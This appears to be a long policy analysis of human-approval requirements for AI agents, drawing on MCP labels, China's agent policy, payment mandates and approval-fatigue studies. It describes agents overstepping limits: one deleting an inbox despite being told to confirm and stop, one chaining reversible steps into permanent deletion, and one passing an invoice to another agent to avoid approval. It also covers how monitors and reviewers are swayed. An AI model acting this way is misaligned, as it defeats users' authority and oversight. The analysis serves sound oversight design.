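In March 2026, developers had five proposals open for new MCP labels or related features. GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote a draft on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps when they used MCP in their own products. Such labels could help an application detect when a session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and then ask for approval. A working group that includes participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic is considering whether labels should also apply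 to a tool's results and whether they should be able to change while the agent runs. The group has also yet to decide how labels should relate to requirements for a human in the loop, according to Model Context Protocol.

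## Decisions reserved for the user: China's policy on agents and payment authorisations

The labels on an agent's tools don't record whether the user wanted the agent to make the choice. Suppose the owner of a company tells the office agent to buy a particular $20,000 machine. The purchase is consequential, but the owner has already decided on it. If the agent adds a $3 cable that nobody mentioned, the possible loss is trivial, but the owner never gave the agent that decision. A trigger based on authority depends on whether the user has kept a decision, delegated it or left it to the agent, so it would stop the cable and let the machine through.

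Authority also differs from access. An agent with the company's bank login can pay anyone, but the login doesn't authorise it to do so. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), similarly states that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

### Point 6 of the Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions that apply this idea to agents in general. In point 6, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the three bodies call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, decisions that need a user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent makes autonomously. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making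 authority" over them. Agents must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

Point 6 does not assign a single action to any of the three classes. That is unsurprising in what Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary, calls a policy document, but it leaves most of the work to others. Geopolitechs lists some of the open cases: whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, email customers, submit government forms or approve loans. A company with an office agent might fill in the classes like this:

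| Class in point 6 | Who makes the choice | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the user | The user, though the agent can prepare the options | Whether to replace the main paper supplier |
| Needs the user's authorisation | The agent, within what the user has permitted | Which shop to buy $200 of paper from |
| Autonomous | The agent | Which invoice to read first |

The classes resemble the tiers "never act", "ask first" and "act freely", but reserving a decision for the user differs from banning the agent from an action. Dayos, the automation company in Singapore's case study, does not let its agent release software even after an engineer has decided to release it. Under point 6, by contrast, once the owner has chosen a new paper supplier, the agent could presumably write to the old one and set up the new account.

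The rule for the middle class of decisions is also looser than an approval requirement, because Point 6 doesn't specify whether a user must authorise each action separately or can authorise many in advance.

The user's final say over autonomous actions is harder to interpret. An agent isn't very autonomous if a clerk has to be able to overrule every action before it happens, but the power to overrule it only afterwards means little once the money has gone to a fraudster. The most workable reading is probably that users can narrow or withdraw the agent's freedom at any time, and can stop or reverse its actions where that is still possible. The right to know then has a practical purpose, because a clerk who never sees what the agent did has no reason to change what it is allowed to do.

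It is also unclear who will set the boundaries. Under point 11, regulators decide where agents may be used in sensitive sectors and key industries, and can require filings, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the three bodies rely more on self-assessment, platform governance and industry self-regulation, and point 13 encourages platforms to write user agreements setting out each side's rights and responsibilities. A platform's terms of service could therefore set the boundary for an ordinary office agent. If accepting those terms counted as authorising everything the agent might do, few decisions would remain in the middle class of decisions.

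The Cyberspace Administration's explanation supports reading point 6 as a rule about authority. In Sinocism's bilingual *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists 越权操作 among the risks of agents. Sinocism translates this as "unauthorized actions", and a more literal translation is "operating beyond one's authority". An agent can exceed its authority without causing damage, as with the $3 cable.

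Lawyers and industry bodies have started to classify actions themselves, and they tend to reintroduce harm as a criterion. In Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, a legal practitioner advises companies that an agent should not, in principle, complete payments, refunds or purchase confirmations from start to finish. The agent can collect the documents, calculate the amount and flag anything unusual. The department concerned and then the finance department review the payment, and management must also approve payments above a set amount. The advice comes closer to banning agents from deleting logs or raising their own permissions.

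A guide for assistant-type agents, released on 10 June by Xinhuanet, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other organisations, requires human review of operations involving funds in financial services (曹 and 向, 2026, *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group, signed a pact on agents that promises users final control over "important matters" (重要事项), according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). That promise is narrower than point 6, which gives users the final say over autonomous actions generally, and it still requires someone to decide which matters are important.

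### The July 2026 guidelines on particular operations

TC260, China's information security standards committee, came closer to operational advice in its guidelines of 1 July. It had consulted on them from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) summarises the main measures as a security assessment before use, security hardening before deployment, strict permission controls throughout and secure erasure of data when the agent is retired. These measures mostly restrict what an agent can access, and a permission control doesn't necessarily require a person's approval.

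A Hong Kong checklist gives a better idea of how the guidelines treat particular operations. The territory's privacy commissioner, the PCPD, drew it up with reference to them and published it in August as an annex to *人工智能(AI)：個人資料保障模範框架* (2026), a supplement on agents to its model framework for personal data. One item is to define high-risk operations in advance and manage them through the agent's security mechanisms. What counts as high-risk is therefore decided before deployment, as in the joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies. But "manage" (管理) could mean blocking an operation, logging it or asking a person to confirm it, so the item is weak evidence that TC260 wants confirmation in every case.

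Other items on the checklist are relevant to permissions given in advance. Under these items, users should grant an agent the fewest permissions it needs, avoid running it with administrator rights and withdraw sensitive permissions promptly. Users can easily neglect to withdraw an unused permission because it causes no trouble until an attacker finds it.

The commissioner's own advice is more explicit about confirmation. The PCPD wants organisations to keep a human in the loop, with final control, when an agent's decision could significantly affect individuals. These decisions include high-risk, irreversible and atypical operations, a list much like Singapore's triggers. The PCPD's examples are sending personal data to third parties, permanently deleting personal data and changing a system's configuration.

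This advice also shows a gap in point 6, which covers only the user's authority. Under Hong Kong's privacy law, an organisation needs a person's consent before using their data for a new purpose. A manager who tells an agent to use old job applications for a marketing campaign has fully authorised it as its user, but only the applicants can consent to that use. The same problem arises outside data protection, as in the case of the assistant that took another customer's place on a gym's waiting list.

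### The Doubao phone

In China, a commercial dispute had already raised the question of whose permission an agent needs. In early December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a smartphone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into its operating system. The agent could read the screen and tap as if it were the user. Within days, many of China's biggest apps had blocked the phone, according to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026). They included Taobao (shopping), Alipay (payments) and WeChat (messaging and payments). WeChat said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls.

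The apps' operators had a serious security argument, since banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. They also had a commercial motive, because an agent that shops for its user takes traffic and data away from their apps. Sacks reports that there is no consensus in China on which mattered more.

The buyer of a Doubao phone had authorised the agent, but Alipay had not agreed to deal with it. Point 6 doesn't settle whether the user's permission is enough in that case. Users also did not always know what they had permitted. A study of six smartphones by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute found that agents used accessibility functions, designed for people with disabilities, to read the screen and operate the phone without notifying the user. Some phones switched the functions off after the task. Others left them on after the agent had ordered a taxi, so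 the agent's permission continued beyond the task it was given for.

### One purchase, authorised in two ways

A payment protocol can give each party evidence of what the user agreed to. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases that agents make. It uses "mandates", which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature that shows who approved them and reveals any later change. In the first version, an intent mandate describes what the user wants, a cart mandate records a specific basket and its price, and a payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

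Suppose the office needs a projector and the clerk is at her desk. The purchase goes roughly as follows:

1. The clerk asks the agent to find a projector for a small meeting room.
2. The agent compares several shops and picks a model that costs $540 with delivery.
3. The shop signs the basket, which commits it to that product and price.
4. The clerk looks at the basket on a trusted device and signs it too.
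5. The agent submits the payment, marked as one for which the user was present.

If the agent or an attacker then swapped in a $740 model, the basket would no longer match the clerk's signature. The fourth step is an ordinary approval requirement, and the signature lets the shop and the bank check that it was met.

Suppose the clerk is going on leave and expects a sale. Before she goes, she signs an intent mandate to buy one refundable projector of at least a given brightness by Friday, for no more than $600. On Thursday night the price of the same model falls from $650 to $540. The shop signs the basket, the agent checks it against the mandate and buys the projector, and the payment mandate shows that the user was not present. The shop can still require her to confirm the basket before the purchase, for example if it isn't sure the product is what she asked for.

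| | Clerk present | Clerk away |
|---|---|---|
| What she signs | One basket at $540 | Conditions that many baskets could meet |
| When she signs | After the agent has chosen | Before the agent has chosen |
| Who picks the model and shop | She does, by accepting the agent's choice | The agent, within her conditions |
| Most she could pay | $540 | $600 |
| Evidence for the bank | Her signature on the basket | Her signature on the conditions |

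In both cases the office gets the same projector from the same shop at the same price, so an approval trigger based on the size of the loss, reversibility or external effects would treat the two purchases alike. They differ only in how the clerk exercised her authority. In the second case she used a standing authorisation, much like the payroll credential at Terminal 3 in Singapore's case studies. Her mandate covers a single purchase, but a mandate of the same form could cover a year of purchases.

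A signature shows that someone with the clerk's key agreed to certain terms, but not that she read them or that the agent understood her. Ordinary software can check a price, a date or a list of shops without relying on the agent's model. But if the mandate specifies "a good projector for a small room", someone or something has to interpret "good", and when the clerk is away that will usually be the agent. A malicious web page could then steer it to a poor projector at $599. The price limit would keep the loss below $600 but wouldn't prevent it.

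### Whether advance authorisation empties the requirement

Suppose the clerk had signed a mandate to "buy whatever the office needs". Every later purchase would be authorised, and the agent could hardly exceed such a broad scope. The company could claim to meet point 6, although nobody had decided on any particular purchase. A sufficiently broad authorisation in effect moves every decision in the second class to the third, even though the records still show the user's authorisation that the second class requires.

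Returning to confirmation for every action is unattractive. Wang Yuan, a Chinese scholar of data law whom Sacks discusses, wants consent to adapt as agents find new uses for data, but warns that large numbers of pop-ups become ineffective. He suggests letting users customise their settings instead, in effect letting them write their own standing authorisations.

The better reply is that narrow limits preserve the user's decision. When the clerk lets the agent buy any refundable projector above a certain brightness for up to $600, she has decided everything she cares about and is more or less indifferent to which one it picks. As a rough test, an authorisation is narrow enough if the user would be content with even the worst thing the agent could do under it.

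The worst case depends on how the limits combine. For example, an attacker could gain control of the office agent, which is authorised to pay suppliers, and use it to make 40 payments in a month.

| Terms of the authorisation | Most the attacker could take in the month |
|---|---|
| Pay suppliers' invoices | Everything in the account |
| At most $500 per payment | $20,000 |
| At most $500 per payment and $2,000 per month | $2,000 |
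| The same, and only to bank accounts already on file | Nothing, unless the attacker controls one of those accounts or can change the details on file |

A limit on each payment gives little protection by itself, because an attacker can split a large sum into smaller payments. The monthly ceiling and the list of accounts provide most of the protection, provided that the bank or software outside the agent enforces them.

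For ordinary mistakes, the cost model used earlier also favours a standing authorisation when payments are small, because checking each payment costs more than it saves.

Limits cannot replace every decision, however. They work for purchases because price, payee and date cover most of what a buyer cares about. Decisions such as accepting a supplier's new contract terms or dismissing an employee cannot be reduced to a few numbers in advance, so they are good candidates for the class that point 6 reserves to users. Limits also go out of date, which is another reason for expiry dates. A clerk who authorised $2,000 a month during an office move may not want the agent to keep spending at that rate afterwards.

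A request to change the payment limit needs more attention than a request to approve a single payment. If a $600 invoice exceeds the $500 limit, the agent might ask the clerk either to approve this payment or to raise the limit to $1,000. She may well raise the limit to save time next month, but that would double the maximum for every later payment, whereas approving the invoice puts $600 at risk once. A company could let the clerk approve the invoice and reserve changes to the limit for the owner.

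## The same actions under each definition

To compare the triggers, suppose the office agent takes seven actions in one day. It looks up a customer's address, deletes an old price list that anyone could restore from a backup in five minutes, and emails a supplier about a late delivery. It buys $20 of printer paper online, releases a new version of the company's web order form, gives a colleague access to the payroll folder, and sends a customer's address to a delivery firm's system for a quote. Each action follows from a task the clerk set, but she never mentioned the action itself.

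| Action | OpenAI 2023 | Six agencies | Singapore | MCP labels | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a customer record | Not required | Undecided | Not required | Not required | Undecided |
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required | Undecided |
| Emailing an outsider | Undecided | Required | Required | Undecided | Undecided |
| Making a $20 purchase | Not required | Required | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
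| Deploying software to production | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Changing access rights | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Sending an outbound data request | Undecided | Required | Undecided | Not required | Undecided |

"Required" means the trigger as written covers the action, and "undecided" means someone would still have to interpret the trigger. Of the 35 cells, 22 are undecided.

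The MCP column assumes that a trusted server labels its tools truthfully. Model Context Protocol suggests that applications skip confirmation for read-only tools and ask before using destructive ones. For tools that interact with outside systems, it suggests checking the results, which is not the same as approving the action. The labels therefore don't settle whether a tool that is neither read-only nor destructive needs approval. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July version of the specification, also recommends confirmation prompts for "operations" and for "sensitive operations". It doesn't define "sensitive", so the labels are the only part of MCP that distinguishes one action from another.

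Every entry in China's column is undecided because point 6 of the Implementation Opinions assigns no action to any class. It also leaves open whether setting a task authorises the steps the task implies. If setting the task is enough, all seven actions could go ahead. If not, the agent would have to ask about every step that doesn't count as its own decision.

### Reasons for the disputed answers

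Reading the record falls outside OpenAI's 2023 trigger because a misread address does little harm. Singapore's list mentions editing sensitive data, though reading needs approval there only if it is outside the agent's usual work. The six agencies' approval rule doesn't mention reading, but their advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks might rule out using this agent on customer records.

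Only the MCP labels would flag the deletion, because they don't account for backups. The agencies are concerned with critical records, and an old price list isn't one. Singapore's example is permanent deletion, but this list can be restored in five minutes, which also makes its deletion a good candidate for the after-the-fact review that Shavit and colleagues describe.

The email needs approval under Singapore's framework, which names "sending communications". It also needs approval under the joint guidance because it leaves the organisation's network. Shavit and colleagues call email "an allowed action", but only in an example where an agent emails a person to get them to do something forbidden. They also ask whether forming a contract should always require approval, and an email to a supplier can come close to forming one. Under the MCP labels, sending an email is not destructive because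 it only adds a message.

The $20 purchase is too small to be the kind of large transaction OpenAI's paper describes. The paper's default assumption that users would rather keep their money doesn't cover it either, because the clerk had asked the agent to keep paper in stock. The joint guidance does cover the purchase, though for the odd reason that the order form leaves the network. A company could drop the requirement by listing the shop as an approved destination. IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions but elsewhere describes an agent that asks for approval only for payments above a predefined amount, so its framework supports either answer. Under the labels, the result for the purchase is the same as for the email.

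None of the five triggers settles whether the software release or the access change needs approval, although Dayos, in Singapore's own case study, bars its agent from both. IMDA also illustrates high autonomy with an agent that deploys features and fixes by itself. IMDA's rule that users cannot give an agent more permissions than they have would block the access change if the user were a clerk who cannot open the payroll folder, but not if the user were a director who can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges, but don't address changes to other people's. A release resembles their example of a system reset only if it interrupts the order form.

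Under OpenAI's trigger, whether the two actions need approval depends on how much the company relies on the order form and what the payroll folder contains. The destructive label depends on how each tool works. A release tool needs the label if it overwrites the running version, but not if it installs the new version beside the old one. Granting access only adds a permission, so a tool for it would need the label only if it could also revoke access.

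Requesting the delivery quote involves network egress, which the agencies name. A tool that fetches a quote changes nothing, so it is labeled read-only and can run without confirmation. IMDA doesn't say whether a request to another company's system counts as a communication. Tencent's coding agent asks for approval before making network requests, but that is one company's setting. Shavit and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's outside contacts to monitored channels, but that doesn't settle whether a person should approve this request.

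### Large payments, permanent deletion and sensitive data

The triggers agree more when the losses are larger. Suppose the payment were $20,000 with no prospect of recovery, and the file were the only copy of the customer database. Both actions would then meet OpenAI's trigger, and Singapore's document lists both kinds. The agencies' document lists the deletion of critical records, and the payment would be high-impact on any ordinary reading. The MCP labels would still cover only the deletion, and China's point 6 would still not settle either case. The agreement is therefore mainly among the three documents whose triggers depend on how much harm an action could do.

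Reading sensitive data is harder to classify. Reading a customer's record changes nothing, so there is formally nothing to reverse. But the agent may later include the data in an email or web request, and nobody can undo that leak. IMDA notes that the risk is higher if the agent can store sensitive data between sessions. If another company runs the underlying model, the record leaves the organization as soon as the agent reads it.

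A company can require approval when the agent reads records or when it sends messages. If the agent reads hundreds of records a day and sends ten messages, requiring approval only for the messages gives the clerk far fewer requests and puts the check just before data could leak. The agencies' egress example works this way. The clerk has to see what each message contains, and the Model Context Protocol helps by recommending that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending them.

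Terminal 3, the data privacy company in Singapore's case studies, keeps salaries and bank details in protected hardware and gives its payroll agent only reference codes for employees. The agent never receives the underlying data, so it cannot leak it, and nobody needs to approve its access.

### A hundred small payments

Suppose the office agent may pay up to $50 without asking, and it makes 100 payments of $20. None needs approval, but together they total $2,000. This kind of problem can arise without an attacker. IMDA describes an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads to excess stock orders in later steps.

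This case needs a cumulative limit, like the monthly ceiling on a standing authorisation. If the clerk has to approve each further $200, the agent stops before the 11th payment and before every tenth one after that, so 100 payments need nine approvals. She also sees a run of identical orders, which is much easier to recognise as a mistake than a single order for $20.

None of the five documents includes a cumulative limit among its general triggers. Singapore's user-set limit applies to single purchases. Terminal 3's ceiling on the total payroll transfer is the closest example in the framework, but it is one company's design. Shavit and colleagues' periodic time-outs would eventually bring in a reviewer, but only after a fixed period, regardless of the total amount.

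IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate also recommend rate limits, mainly to prevent excessive tool use and interrupt runaway tasks. Combining a limit of ten payments a month with a limit of $50 per payment would cap monthly spending at $500. This is a crude way to limit cumulative spending, because it would also block an eleventh payment of only $1.

MCP requires servers to limit the rate of requests, but it does not give applications a running total. According to Model Context Protocol, the July version has no protocol-level session, so a server cannot assume that a request is related to the previous one. A shop that needs to remember a basket gives it an identifier, which the model must include in later requests. If the spending limit applied to each basket, the agent could exceed it by opening a new one, perhaps by accident. It is safer for the bank to keep a total for the whole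 account, which also prevents a company with five agents from spending five times the limit.

### Reversible steps with a permanent result

The clerk asks the agent to free up disk space. The agent moves the backup copy of the customer files to the trash, since the originals are still in place. It then moves the originals there too, because they are old and the trash keeps files for 30 days. Finally, it shortens that period to one day. Anyone could undo each step when the agent takes it, but two days later the files are permanently deleted.

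Here the clerk needs to approve the plan, so that she sees all three steps together before the agent takes the first. IMDA comes closest to this rule when it suggests letting a person edit the agent's plan before it goes ahead in complex cases. But that advice is about how approval is given, and none of IMDA's four triggers for approval covers a plan made up of harmless-looking steps.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mandatory approval for "decision-making steps", which would cover the plan if an organisation counted planning as one of them. Shavit and colleagues treat an agent's failure to combine individually reliable steps as a problem for testing. The MCP labels describe single tools, and China's point 6 refers to decisions but does not mention plans.

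Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. IMDA warns that agents can drift from an earlier plan, and agents often choose later steps based on what they find. Software would therefore have to compare each action with the approved steps and ask for approval again when one differs. On a long, unpredictable task, that could bring back most of the interruptions that plan approval was supposed to prevent.

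The company could instead specify the result it wants to prevent. For example, the storage system could refuse any change that leaves a customer file with no copy outside the trash. That rule would stop the agent at the second step, whatever its plan. This approach works only for losses that someone has thought of in advance.

### A decisive step handed to another agent

Suppose the office agent needs approval for every payment, while a second agent has a standing authorisation to pay any invoice marked "checked". The office agent marks a $20,000 invoice as checked and passes it on. The office agent needs no approval because it has paid nothing, and the second agent stays within its authorisation, so the company pays $20,000 without a person having looked at the invoice.

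The joint guidance includes a similar scenario, in which several agents share the work of approving a payment and the organisation struggles to determine which agent or design choice caused an error.

The approval requirement should follow the task, so the same rule applies to this payment whichever agent makes it. When handing off the task, the first agent would pass on the limits on the task and a record of any approval a person had given. The second agent could not accept the first agent's mark in place of a person's approval.

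The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls on handoffs and a ban on unapproved delegation that lacks an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. With that record, a payment system could trace the invoice back to the office agent. The guidance doesn't expressly extend the first agent's approval requirement to later agents in the chain. This leaves a gap if an organisation's rule covers only one agent, but not if it classes the payment itself as high-impact, because every agent then needs approval to make it.

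IMDA advises that agents generally should not be able to transfer their authority. That prevents the office agent from lending its powers to another agent, but here the second agent uses its own powers. IMDA also acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty when agents create sub-agents. MSD, a drug company in another of its case studies, reduces the problem by confining agents in outside vendors' software to that software by default.

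Under MCP, a server that requires users to log in should check the caller's authorisation every time it receives a basket's identifier, so having the identifier isn't enough to authorise payment. The check doesn't show whether a person approved the purchase. China's Opinions forbid agents to exceed the user's authorisation and call for research on agents' identities and on trusted connections between agents, but contain no rule for handoffs.

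### Lists of actions and general criteria

In most of the table's cells where approval is required, the reason is that the definition names the action. Singapore's framework requires approval for the email because it lists "sending communications", and the agencies require it for three of the actions because they list "network egress". Software can enforce such a list because it only has to recognise the action. But the same list requires approval for a $20 purchase of paper and does not cover the release of new software or the change to access rights.

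Criteria such as "high impact" can cover both of those, as well as actions nobody has thought of yet, but someone has to decide which actions meet them. The agent's model can decide as it works, which lets it respond to unforeseen circumstances, but it may be wrong or under an attacker's influence. The organisation can instead decide beforehand, when it has time to check its answers, though it cannot foresee every case. IMDA prefers fixed rules but accepts that a model may do better where a risk is hard to define, as with harmful content.

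An organisation can use criteria to decide which actions go on its list. Willison (2025) describes one such method, by Tim Kellogg, in which every tool gets a colour. Red tools expose the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue tools involve a "critical action", meaning something an attacker should not be able to trigger. Deciding what is critical takes judgement, but once the tools are labelled, software can keep an agent from combining red and blue ones.

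Lists go out of date when the tools change, and an MCP server can add tools while an agent is in use. For a tool that can run any database query, the company would also have to list types of query.

According to Model Context Protocol, Jonathan Hefner, one of its maintainers, objected to an early draft of a proposal for new labels because he couldn't see how they would change an application's behavior. The same objection applies to "high impact" until someone decides which requests the software should hold for human approval.

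For the office agent, the company could list payments above $50, emails to new addresses, software releases and access changes as needing approval, and routine reading as not needing it. The software would hold any action on neither list, much as Singapore's framework denies actions that have no approval policy. Once a month, the company could review the held requests and use the broader criteria to decide which kinds of action to let through in future.

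## What makes an approval meaningful

In Singapore's framework, IMDA sets conditions for the approval request, the person who answers it and the answers they can give. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people still miss many wrong actions, although better requests seem to help.

### The request, the approver and the answer

IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk instead of long logs or raw data. The office agent's request might read: "Pay $4,800 to a new supplier. The invoice is $600 more than the order." The second sentence gives the clerk a reason to question the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether anyone could recover from the action. When a coding agent wants to edit a file, the prompt could mention that the earlier version is still in the project's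 history.

It is less clear whether a request should include the agent's reasons. AWS favors including them, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews risky actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the tools' outputs, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. People may be just as easy to persuade, so the facts in a request should preferably come from records such as the order and the invoice.

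The approver also has to know the subject. IMDA's example is someone who has an agent write software but lacks the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust. In the office, the clerk can check an invoice but probably not a change to the order form's code, so the company would have to send code changes to someone else. IMDA also recommends training approvers in the mistakes agents commonly make, such as relying on an outdated policy. X0PA, the recruitment software company, teaches its users that its agents can misread unusual careers and that their assessments are less certain for candidates with little data on file.

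A yes or no is enough for a simple action, such as opening a database, but IMDA suggests letting the approver edit an agent's plan. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the user either confirm an action or take back control to change its details or add context. Editing is useful when a payment is right except for the amount. A clerk who can only approve or refuse has to restart the task to correct it, and may let a small error through to avoid that.

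For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring approvers to write a reason before they approve or reject. Because both answers take the same effort, the rule doesn't push busy approvers towards approving. AWS recommends logging a reason for every decision, but on routine requests people would probably soon paste in the same sentence each time. If nobody answers, the framework's default is to refuse the action.

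### Tencent's CodeBuddy

IMDA uses CodeBuddy to illustrate several of these conditions. Its default rules depend on the type of action.

| Type of action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files and folders | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, valid for the session |
| Running a shell command | Approval, permanent for that project or command |
| Making a network request | Approval |
| Using an outside tool through MCP | Allow, ask or deny rules, plus a trust check when a new server connects |

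Shell commands are the hardest to judge, because a single line can combine several operations in abbreviated form. CodeBuddy explains complex ones in plain language. In the case study's example, it proposes a command to back up a database and explains that the command will compress the backup, save it to a named folder and leave the original unchanged.

The explanation is far more useful than the command alone, but it calls the backup "a read-only operation", which could mislead a user about the result. The command only reads the database, but it leaves a second copy of all the data in a folder, and a user should know that if other people can open the folder. An explanation can also be wrong, especially if the model that wrote it misunderstood the task.

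Approval prompts that show only the command are a known problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds uninformative approval prompts in 31 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A plain-language explanation would help only if it covered the script's contents.

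### Enforcement by software

Human approval depends on the agent stopping to ask for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

The clerk's rule, "ask before you pay," was only an instruction. The office agent might lose sight of it during a long task, or conclude that she had already approved the payments when she asked it to settle the invoices. If software enforces the rule, the agent has no bank login and sends its request to a separate program, which pays only if it has a record that the clerk approved that payee and amount. The agent can still misunderstand the rule, but no money is released as a result.

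For the personal assistant OpenClaw, the *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* from Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA) recommends approval workflows and permission gates, "not just prompt-layer instructions". *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (May 2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, recommends enforcing approval in this way for financial transactions, code that runs in live systems, deletion of critical data and messages sent on an organisation's behalf.

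IMDA wants critical safeguards, such as the off-switch and the limits on outgoing traffic, to run in a part of the system that the agent cannot reach or modify. The same reasoning applies to approval rules, since an agent that can edit the settings file containing a rule can bypass it almost as easily as it can ignore an instruction.

The program also has to identify who gave an approval. OpenClaw often treats anything from a connected chat channel as trusted, so in a shared channel it may take instructions from any member. If the company collected approvals there, a colleague with no authority over payments could approve one. IMDA suggests restricting who can post or adding a separate approval step.

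IMDA advises organisations to test how an agent handles approvals before they deploy it. In its example, a tester asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checks that it pauses, shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. The tester should also try long, multi-step tasks and check what the agent does after a refusal. Timing is part of the test too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action is merely notifying its user.

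### Frequent requests and approval fatigue

Software can guarantee that someone clicked "approve", but not that they read the request. The main objection to approval requirements is that frequent requests turn approval into a formality. Ben Green made a similar point about earlier systems in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect, so they can lend legitimacy to flawed systems without making those systems safer.

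Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it, adds to the problem because it can affect even the first request of the day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone are little evidence of how carefully users review prompts. As the company acknowledges, most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, which a careful user would also have approved.

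A better test is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue would predict. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

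These results call for some caution because Anthropic published them to support making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Still, 13.6% is far below the 60% of errors that the attentive clerk in the cost model notices.

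The comparison is also with ordinary users rather than careful ones. In a test, an earlier version of auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

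### Whether people notice a wrong action

People make better approval decisions when the request gives them more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, half of which breached the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor report.csv, a harmless-sounding file that contains the raw invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

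| What the request showed | Wrong actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

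Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last version only arranged the information more clearly, including by stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

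The volunteers took twice as long to answer the best request as the short description, and they found it more demanding. IMDA's advice to keep requests short can therefore conflict with its advice to make the risk clear. Half the requests in the experiment were wrong, so the volunteers were probably more alert than an office clerk who sees one bad payment in a hundred.

Skilled people also miss errors in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills built small pieces of software with a coding agent. The researchers warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, and some of the agent's code contained a defect that those checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result four or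 five out of five. Reviewing code differs from approving a payment, but both require the person to look for a problem that nothing has flagged.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible actions. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm used it for several tasks at once. Ten of 12 attempts to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, though the cart held only two.

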